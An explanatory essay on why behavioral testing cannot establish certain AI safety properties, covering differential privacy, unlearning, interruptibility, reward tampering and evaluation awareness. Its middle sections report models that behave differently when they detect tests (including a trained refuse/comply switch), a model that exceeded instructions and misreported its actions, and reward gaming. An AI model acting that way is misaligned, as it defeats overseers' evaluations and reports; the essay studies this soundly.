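# Safety properties of training processes and incentives that behavioral testing cannot reveal

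## Training, testing and three kinds of safety property

Developers usually judge the safety of an AI system by running it on chosen inputs and examining the outputs, but this method cannot answer some questions about safety. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate a patient's blood pressure, and both give the same estimate for every patient a doctor could possibly describe. Only the first model was trained on the record of a patient who has since asked the hospital to stop using it. No test of the models' estimates can show which one was trained on that record.

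Testers may be unable to determine some safety properties from a finished system's answers. One is whether the developer used a given record in training. Others concern how the system learns or what its objective would reward it for doing. Computer scientists have precisely defined several of these properties and proved that certain designs have them. How useful such a proof is, and what else could count as evidence, depends on the kind of property.

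### How training makes a model

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's details into an estimate or a question into a paragraph of text. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets. A large language model has billions of them. The training process consists of the data, the objective the developer wants the model to score well on, the rule for adjusting the parameters, and random choices such as the order in which records come up. Changing any of these may or may not produce a different model.

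In supervised learning, each record pairs an input with the right output. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe the usual training method in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the right one. The training program takes a small batch of records, works out for each record which change to the parameters would lower the loss, averages those changes, and moves the parameters a small step in the average direction. It repeats this batch by batch until the loss hardly falls any more.

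A single training step can produce the same model from different data. Suppose the model is one number, w, that serves as the estimate for every patient, and the loss is the squared error (w − y)², where y is a patient's true reading. The slope of this loss is 2(w − y). If w starts at 120 and the batch holds two patients with readings of 130 and 134, the slopes are −20 and −28, which average −24. A step size of 0.1 then moves w to 120 + 0.1 × 24 = 122.4. If two other patients, each with a reading of 132, replace the original two, both slopes are −24 and w again moves to 122.4, so the model is the same even though neither original patient is in the data.

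Such a coincidence is harder to arrange with millions of parameters, but Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches for standard models and datasets whose updates matched the original ones to within a small error. So in the hospital's case, even an inspector who could read every parameter, as well as the model's answers, might not learn whose records went in. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "unlearning" a record has a clear meaning only for the algorithm that does it, not for the resulting parameters.

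Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it correct answers to learn from. The system, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, and a reward function gives the results a numerical score. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Reward is only a proxy for the task the designer has in mind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites the example of a program that learned a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. The program kept going around a small circle, hitting the same boost each time, and did not finish the race. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

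Both methods adjust a model according to its outputs on the inputs that come up in training, and they leave unconstrained any behavior the objective does not score. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines one such behavior, whether a model reports its own failures. This can differ between retrainings, even when the runs continue from the same half-trained state. The experiments used controlled tasks, so they do not show how often deployed systems vary in this way. But they suggest that testing one model is not enough to test the process that made it, and the paper recommends measuring such behavior across several retrainings.

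A behavioral test means running a finished system on chosen inputs and judging its outputs. This includes standard question sets and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. Some agents are not finished in this sense, because they keep modifying themselves while in use. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a certificate for such an agent's current policy does not cover the learner that will produce its later policies.

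### Three kinds of property

An input-output property is one we could determine if we knew what a system would output on every possible input (or, for a system that acts at random, the probability of every output). Whether a bridge holds a ten-tonne truck is an input-output property, and we can test it by driving the truck onto the bridge. Whether the bridge holds every permitted load in every wind and at every temperature is also an input-output property, but nobody can test every combination.

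AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation beforehand. The testers had not tried the right inputs, though nothing about the model's history was hidden. Some models can now recognize an evaluation and adjust their behavior to it, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on the international assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. This makes testing harder, but a record of such a model's behavior on every input would still reveal the adjustment, because the signs of a test are part of the input.

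A process property concerns how something came about. A fair lottery draw and a rigged one can produce the same six winning numbers, so you have to inspect the machine and watch it run to know whether the draw was fair. Similarly, two systems with identical behavior can differ in a process property, as the hospital's two models do.

How a result is produced can matter even when the behavior is identical. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this for privacy with two examples. In the first, a member of staff at a school publishes a "representative" ninth-grade average of 3.5. The figure gives away very little about anybody if she averaged over a large class, but if she just took the first student in the alphabet, it gives away that student's grades to anyone who knows the method. In the second, she combines the most common first name, the most common surname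 and the class averages into "John Smith", aged fourteen, with an average of 3.1, and a week later a real John Smith joins the class. The statement looks like a gross breach of his privacy but reveals nothing about him, because his records weren't used to produce it. What a release gives away depends on the relation between the data and the result, which can't be determined from the result alone.

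An incentive property concerns what an objective would reward in a given environment, whether or not a given system acts on it. A salesperson on commission can earn more by talking customers into things they do not need. That is true of an honest salesperson as much as of a pushy one, and it is true on a day when the shop is empty. One learns it by reading the contract and knowing something about the customers. (The customers matter. A clerk who earns the same commission on train tickets, from passengers who have already decided where to go, has little to gain from pressure.)

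*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a software example of this kind, in which a system recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on, so a policy may gain clicks by making the user's opinions more predictable. The designers wanted the system to suit the user's interests without manipulating anyone. They can identify the problem before training anything, from the objective and a causal account of the user. A particular recommender's behavior is evidence about whether it has learned to exploit this incentive, which is a separate question.

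Current proposals depend on conditions like these. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases its safety argument partly on the rule that training feedback must never reward the predictor for the effects its predictions have when people use them. Testing the predictor's answers could not establish that its developers had followed this rule.

### Five properties with exact definitions

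Differential privacy is a process property. It limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result of a computation. Training a model is one such computation, as the privacy specialist Ted notes in *Why differential privacy is awesome*. Data deletion is also a process property. It requires that after the owner removes a record, the model should be as if training had never included it. There is some dispute about how to state this requirement. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that "as if retrained" definitions are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a substitute that an auditor could check statistically from outputs.

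Safe interruptibility is a process property that a learning rule has if interrupting the agent during learning does not change the behavior it converges to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that staff must shut down and carry indoors whenever it rains. Under some learning rules, the robot learns a bias toward staying inside. Two robots trained with different learning rules could carry boxes the same way today, yet only one might be safely interruptible, if nobody has interrupted either of them so far.

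The absence of an incentive to tamper with reward is an incentive property. An agent tampers when it gains reward by interfering with whatever computes the reward, or with the information used to compute it, instead of doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for designs under which such interference would not help the agent get reward. This property is attractive because it still holds for more capable agents, which may find more ways to tamper but have no more reason to use them.

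The remaining example, quantilization, has a bound that is an input-output property. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to choose, ranks them by a stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, reports that picking from the top tenth has an expected cost at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. Anyone who knew the probability and cost of every action could confirm this bound by calculation. Observing the system may not confirm it, because rare actions can add a lot to the expected cost. An action with a one-in-a-million chance and a cost of $1 billion adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every decision, but ten thousand trials would miss it about 99% of the time.

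These ideas vary widely in how close they are to practical use. By 2018, users of differential privacy included Google, Apple, Uber and the US Census Bureau, according to Nissim and colleagues. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

### What "guarantee" means

A guarantee, in this literature, is a conclusion that follows from stated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Someone who accepts the proof has to trust the world model and the specification, but no longer the system's good record in tests.

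Quantilization is a simple example of the transfer. Suppose an operator believes that actions from the trusted distribution do $2 of damage each on average. Actions picked from the top tenth would then do at most $20 of damage each on average. If the operator has misjudged the distribution and the true average is $2,000, the theorem still holds, but the ceiling is $20,000.

Other assumptions are easier to overlook. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard learning rule, is safely interruptible, but the proof requires, among other conditions, that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other. A robot that can fall down a stairwell and be unable to get out does not meet this condition. In differential privacy, the proof covers an algorithm that adds random noise, but much of the risk lies in the software that implements it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns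 that noise applied in the wrong way can endanger privacy. Its guidance on judging such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). Assumptions can also go unstated. Everitt and colleagues complain that earlier work on reward tampering did not always make clear which safety property a method provides, or under what conditions.

Guarantees are still worth pursuing. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that failures later fell below 0.4 percent per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of structures. These figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from theory rather than better materials and inspection, but theory very likely contributed. Tests also depend on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test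 driver intervening, that is good evidence of a low failure rate on roads like the ones it drove. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, conditions on the road will have changed, and the million miles will be weaker evidence of the car's safety.

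## What a sample of behavior can and cannot establish

If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its developers can use the statistical rule of three to estimate how high its true intervention rate might be. When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A million miles without an intervention therefore suggests a rate below about three interventions per million miles.

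### Rare failures

The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose the system fails any one test with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. (This is not the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.)

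If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is 300 times too high if the developer needs a failure rate of one in a million. A system that fails a hundred times as often as the developer can accept would still pass all 10,000 tests about 37% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or 4.7 million with one. For a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000.

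Tests are also often less independent than they look. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each 100 times, the rewordings may tend to pass or fail together. The 10,000 results then provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones would, and the ceiling on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Red-teamers, who search deliberately for bad outputs, find them much faster than random sampling would, but their success rate does not measure how often ordinary users will run into the same problem.

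### Behavior that depends on the test

Running more tests lowers the upper bound on a model's failure rate only for situations like the ones tested. If a restaurant cleans its kitchen when it expects an inspector, passing a thousand announced inspections gives diners no more evidence about its cleanliness on an ordinary day than passing one.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this problem for AI. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. The signal could be a phrase in the instructions or the format of the questions, and the model need not understand what it means. The definition therefore covers both a model that has overfitted to a test's format and one that pursues different goals when nobody is checking. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis about the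 model's overall behavior that assigns the same probabilities to test results as the true hypothesis does. Testing cannot narrow the possibilities further than this set.

The main theorem assumes that testers see the model's behavior in only a finite set of situations, that some of the possible models can behave differently depending on the signal, and that at least two possible models behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Then no test confined to those situations can determine which of these models the tester has.

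The proof is short because the last assumption nearly contains the conclusion. It would also work for two models that could not recognize a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason to expect the models to differ in real use but not in testing, so repeating the same tests will never reveal the difference.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always line the bridge across the lava, but in deployment they are there only half the time. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another avoids it only when it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%.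 The test had measured the second agent's failure rate precisely, but only for bridges with guardrails.

In a further experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on pairs of examples with the same user request but different opening instructions. The model learned to answer with the label REFUSE when the instructions signaled an evaluation and COMPLY when they signaled deployment. On new requests with the same two sets of instructions, it gave the intended label every time. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen a model that always refused.

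The switch was fragile. Over 2,880 trials with reworded instructions, half meant to signal evaluation and half deployment, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. It produced no valid label in two thirds of the trials. In the remaining 960 it answered REFUSE 959 times, including 501 times when the instructions were meant to signal deployment. So it had learned to respond to particular wording, not to a general idea of being tested. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can deliberately be used to produce a model with hidden, test-dependent behavior, but not how often such behavior arises by accident.

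Current models often recognize tests. AI developers report on this in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral audits, evidence from inside the model indicated that it was considering whether it was in a test. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models did. However, what a model writes is an incomplete guide to whether it recognizes a test. Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell evaluations from real use without saying so, according to a passage from its system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

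These reports measure whether a model recognizes a test, whereas Santos-Grueiro's definition requires its behavior to change as a result. A model can suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway, so the 29% is not the share of test results that are wrong. Anthropic judged that awareness of tests and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behavior, though it called both trends worth watching.

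Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper bound on the difference in behavior that remains. Suppose the model is equally likely to be in a test or in use, and let I be the information, in natural-logarithm units, that its input carries about which it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is zero, there is no difference, and if I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This bound is reassuring about common behavior, but much less so about rare failures. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million would require I to be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

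Even perfectly realistic tests can miss a fault that somebody planted. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide certain faults in a model so that no feasible number of queries will find them.

### Claims about pairs of runs

Some claims are hard to test because they compare one run of a system with another. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the rejection alone does not show whether the software discriminates. Somebody has to submit a second application that differs only in, say, the applicant's name. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that requirements about information flow and robustness also involve comparing runs.

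Computer scientists call the record of a single run a trace. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. "Nobody opens a file without permission" is a trace property, and a single run that violates it shows that the system lacks it. Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties for requirements that trace properties cannot express. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system has it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of those sets.

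Suppose a program's public output must not depend on a secret number. One program always prints 7, and another prints the secret plus two. If the secret is 5, both print 7. If the secret is 6, the second program prints 8, and comparing its two runs reveals the leak. Neither run reveals the leak alone, because a harmless program that always prints 7 could have produced the first, and one that always prints 8 could have produced the second.

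For randomized programs, the comparison is between probabilities. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) expresses differential privacy this way, using the example of a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone who has done the activity says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, which corresponds to a privacy parameter of ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer learns nothing about this ratio from a single "yes", because it could have come from a survey in which everyone told the truth.

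A hyperproperty is still a fact about behavior, since the complete set of a system's runs determines whether the system has it. When the claim is that training protects privacy, the system is the training process, and each run of it produces one finished model. A tester who knew a model's answer to every possible question would therefore know the output of only one run. This is why the hospital could not learn, however many questions it asked, which of its two models was trained on the patient's record.

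A tester who can re-run the system is in a much better position. One method, called self-composition, runs two copies side by side and treats them as a single larger system. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, use it to turn claims about pairs of runs into claims that existing software can check. For systems too large to check exhaustively, Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, draw runs at random until the evidence favors one answer strongly enough to meet error rates the tester chose in advance. Their method quickly got the right answer in four case studies, one of which looked for secrets leaking through the time that encryption takes. It requires that the true probabilities not be too close to the threshold being checked.

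The same approach could work for training, but each run would require training another model. A privacy bound has to hold for rare results as well as common ones, so confirming it by sampling can take far more runs than refuting it. Researchers can also run a learning rule in many simulated environments, or train variants of a model to investigate the model's goals.

Some hyperproperties are hard to refute even by re-running the system. Koleini and colleagues describe one form of secrecy in which every run must have a counterpart that looks the same to outsiders but involves no secret input. A tester who has not seen a run's counterpart cannot tell whether it is missing or has not come up yet. Re-running does not settle incentive properties either, because an objective may reward actions that no system has yet learned to take.

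### A claimed limit on certifying alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues for a broader limit on certifying that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues its intended objectives. Agarwal claims that a certification procedure can have any two of three properties (soundness, generality and tractability) but not all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general procedure covers every possible input and accepts every aligned system. A tractable procedure has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

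The theorem's conditions contradict each other. The first is that alignment depends only on which output the system gives for each input. The second is that two systems with the same output for every input can differ in alignment. No property satisfies both, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. If the two conditions are instead about different notions of alignment, the parts of the proof do not combine into a result about either notion.

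Most of the evidence for the second condition also fails to establish it. Agarwal cites agents trained on a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin. In training, they behaved just like agents that pursue the coin, but the two kinds of agent behave differently when the coin is moved, so they do not behave the same on every input. Two systems that did would also behave the same on unfamiliar inputs. They might still respond differently to further training, which matters for agents that keep learning while in use, but that is a narrower claim than the one the theorem requires.

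The argument also assumes that a procedure with limited time can examine the system on only finitely many inputs. This is true of a tester who can only ask questions, but a verifier who can read the model may be able to draw conclusions about every input. In the one-number blood-pressure model, a verifier who reads that w is 122.4 knows the model's answer for every possible patient. Similarly, if a developer adds a final step that forces every output into a safe range, an inspector can confirm from a few lines of code that no input will produce an output outside it.

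An inspector who relies on such simple proofs will reject some systems that are safe for more complicated reasons, so the inspection will not meet Agarwal's standard of generality. Agarwal accepts that certification becomes possible again if some aligned systems are allowed to fail it. Rejecting safe systems would be a serious drawback for a regulator who has to judge whatever companies submit. It is less of a problem for a developer, who can choose a design that is easy to check.

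The rest of the argument relies on older and sounder results. For a common type of neural network, checking even a simple requirement is NP-complete, so no method can handle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For idealized language models with unlimited memory or precision, no algorithm can decide every case. Both results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check. Agarwal is also right that finitely many test results cannot prove a claim about infinitely many inputs, though they can support a statistical claim like those the rule of three provides.

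### What a failed test establishes

A failed test is often more conclusive than a passed one. One clear counterexample disproves the claim that a model never exceeds its instructions, however many tests the model has passed.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The tests showed that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

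OpenAI could act on these results without knowing how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Even if the model recognized the test, it still overstepped its instructions. The failure is also evidence about the training process, because it shows that the process can produce a model that behaves this way, even if the next model it produces passes every test.

Testers can draw the wrong lesson from a failure if the scenario is so artificial that nothing like it would happen in use, or if the grader misread a harmless action. But failures can reasonably change a developer's view of more than the behavior they involve. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents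 involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

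## Differential privacy as a property of a training algorithm

The hospital's patient may not mind which of the two models used her record, as long as nobody can learn much about her from that model. Differential privacy offers a version of this protection by making any given result of training almost as likely with her record as without it.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, and researchers soon added a second parameter, δ, to the original ε. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

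Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

(The bound on a quantilizer's expected cost comes from an inequality of the same kind.)

Two datasets are neighbors if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. Some researchers instead define neighbors as datasets that differ by replacing one record with another. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey led by Google researchers, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat the guarantee under this second definition as about twice as strong for the same ε, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

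The definition covers every two neighboring datasets, including ones the developer will never collect, so a patient with an extreme reading of 220 gets the same protection as one with a reading of 120. Either dataset can be D, so the bound limits how much a record can raise or lower the probability of a result.

The bound must hold for every set S, so it covers whatever the attacker chooses to look for. S could be all the models that give a certain patient an estimate above 150, or all those that reproduce a certain sentence. An algorithm that prints somebody's record in one of every thousand runs violates the bound unless δ is at least 0.001.

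The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, so the bound holds even against an attacker who knows every other record. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an attacker who knows how the training works, can read the model's parameters and controls the rest of the data.

The parameter ε sets the largest allowed ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, her record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make the result 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 8, about 3,000 times.

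The other parameter, δ, loosens the guarantee. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ, and does nothing else, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a thousand, it would publish about a thousand of them, so developers try to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records. Practical algorithms usually fail less severely. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains that for many of them, δ is roughly the chance of getting a weaker guarantee than ε, rather than no guarantee.

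### Why no single model is private

Suppose a training process sets the hospital's one-number model to the exact average of the patients' readings. The average is 122.4 with a certain patient in the data and 122.1 without her. Let S contain only 122.4. The process produces a model in S with probability 1 from the first dataset and probability 0 from the second, so no ε satisfies the inequality unless δ is 1.

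A second process limits each patient's influence on the average and adds random noise. Suppose it also produces 122.4. The hospital then has two identical models, but only the second came from a private process. Calling a model "private" is shorthand for a claim about the process that made it. The definition of differential privacy compares two probability distributions over models, and a finished model is a single draw from one of them.

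A useful private algorithm has to be random. If a deterministic algorithm gives different outputs for two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a record at a time must change the output at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbors, and the algorithm violates the inequality on them just as the exact average did.

Kifer and colleagues conclude that black-box testing cannot in general establish differential privacy, because the inequality has to hold for every pair of neighboring datasets and every output. They would rely mainly on a mathematical proof, and use code review and tests to check whether the software matches it. A test can catch a false claim of privacy, which is the purpose of a privacy audit.

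### Randomized response

In the coin-flip survey described earlier, each participant gives the true answer with probability 3/4, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The survey is simple enough to check completely. The ratio of 3 holds for a "no" as well as for a "yes", and there are no other answers to consider, so δ = 0. (Neighbors here differ in one participant's true answer.)

The researcher can still learn about the group. If a fraction p of the participants have done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" answers suggest that p is about 30%. But this estimate is less precise than one from truthful answers. With 1,000 participants, its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, against 1.4 if everyone had told the truth, and matching that precision would take about four and a half times as many people. Training a private model involves the same tradeoff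 between privacy and precision, and data from enough people can again make up for the noise.

### What ε allows an attacker to learn

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record was in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the result's probability with the record to its probability without it. When δ is zero, this ratio is at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach odds of at most about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73%.

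| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| ln 3 (the survey) | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker may fall far short of them. But at ε = 8 the bound is so high that the theorem guarantees almost no protection against someone who only wants to know whether a person took part. Anyone who uses ε = 8 to hide participation is mostly relying on attacks being weaker than the theorem permits. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless call values below ten reasonable, and reserve "strong" for those under one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) is more doubtful about how much ε = 8 protects people in the worst case.

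A guarantee with a large ε protects secrets better when they are hard to guess. If an attacker has one chance in 10¹⁶ of guessing a sixteen-digit number, multiplying the odds by 2,981 raises that chance to only about three in 10¹³.

### How private training works

Abadi and colleagues' method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits each record's influence at every step of training. An alternative is to train the model in the usual way and add noise to the finished parameters, but they explain that nobody has a good general bound on how much one record can change those parameters, and that enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

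Suppose the hospital has a million records. At each step, the training program includes each record with probability q = 0.01, independently of the others, which gives a batch of about 10,000. Any one patient is absent from about 99% of the steps, and an observer does not know which ones. This reduces the privacy loss per step to roughly q times what it would be if every step used every record. Without the sampling, the proof would still hold, but the developer would need far more noise or far fewer steps for the same ε.

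The sampling used in training has to match the sampling assumed in the privacy proof, because a guarantee calculated for one scheme does not automatically hold for another. Abadi and colleagues assumed in their analysis that each record is picked independently, but said that in practice programs shuffle the records and divide them into batches for efficiency.

The program then computes each record's gradient, the slope of the loss for each parameter, and clips it. If the gradient's length is greater than a limit C, the program scales it down to length C. In the one-number model, with w at 120, a patient with a reading of 130 has a slope of −20 and one with a reading of 220 has a slope of −200. With C = 30, the first slope is unchanged and the second becomes −30. Adding or removing any patient, however unusual, now changes the sum of the slopes by at most 30. Without clipping, one patient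 could change the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise could hide every possible record.

Developers who clip gradients for other reasons often clip the batch average, which takes less computation. That would be a poor substitute here, because one extreme record could move the average from one end of the allowed range to the other, a change of up to 2C. Clipping each record's gradient before averaging limits the change to C divided by the batch size.

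Next, the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients and divides by the expected batch size. With σ = 4 and C = 30, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 120. Dividing by a batch size of 10,000 patients reduces this to 0.012, which is negligible next to an average slope of −24. With a batch of ten, it would be 12, half the size of the slope. This is the main reason private training needs large batches.

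If the developer left out the noise, only the random sampling could hide whether the patient was in the dataset. Whenever she was in the batch, the step could produce parameters that were impossible without her. For a single step, δ could therefore be as high as q, the probability that she is in the batch, and it would approach 1 over thousands of steps.

Once the program has added noise to the average, later computations cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again, a property known as post-processing. The guarantee therefore covers every intermediate version of the model, the final version, and every answer the model later gives, and it holds against attacks that have not been invented yet.

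Finally, the developer adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. This does not change the model, but without it the developer could claim a guarantee only for a single step. Basic composition adds up the values of ε, which gives a valid bound but a looser one than necessary. The privacy loss of a particular outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the patient's data. This loss varies with the noise, and some steps happen to suggest that the patient's data was included while others suggest that it was not. The losses partly cancel, so the total tends to grow more like the square root of the number of steps.

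Abadi and colleagues used this in a method they called the moments accountant. It bounds the moments of the privacy loss at each step (numbers that describe how widely the loss is spread), adds up their logarithms, and converts the total into ε and δ at the end. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a hundred passes through the data gave ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier theorem. Quadrupling the training to four hundred passes only about doubled ε, to 2.55. The algorithm was equally private before, and the moments accountant made it possible to prove a tighter bound. Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss and often give even tighter bounds.

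The method also has to be implemented correctly in software. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes a Google library for private training, says that a correct implementation needs tightly coupled parts, while ordinary training libraries keep them loosely coupled. This makes the method hard to implement correctly and hard to check.

### What the guarantee costs

In early results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, differential privacy substantially reduced accuracy. Abadi and colleagues reached 67%, 70% and 73% with ε at 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 86% for the same design without privacy. They also used a second set of photographs, which they treated as public, to help with training. In later work that Modi and colleagues summarize, the best accuracy was about 60% for ε near 1, and getting above 80% took an ε of about 8, while non-private models exceeded 99%.

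Language models are a harder case because they are much larger and people expect them to know particular facts. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences.

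VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 51.8 on a set of easy science questions. The non-private Gemma 3 of the same size scored 39.8 and 71.3. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma roughly comparable to non-private models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2, which scored 6.0 and 51.1. Privacy explains only part of the gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2.

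They also tested for memorized text by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text. By the rule of three, this suggests a memorization rate below about three in a million for passages sampled and prompted this way. The proof also covers rarer passages and more effective prompts, but only guarantees the bound set by ε = 2.

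Developers can keep improving ordinary language models with more computation, but private models eventually almost stop improving unless the developer also finds more data or accepts a larger ε. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters under 18 levels of noise and fitted curves to the results. With 10²² arithmetic operations, they estimate that the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for a non-private one. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the best result takes about 10²⁰ operations, and more computation adds little.

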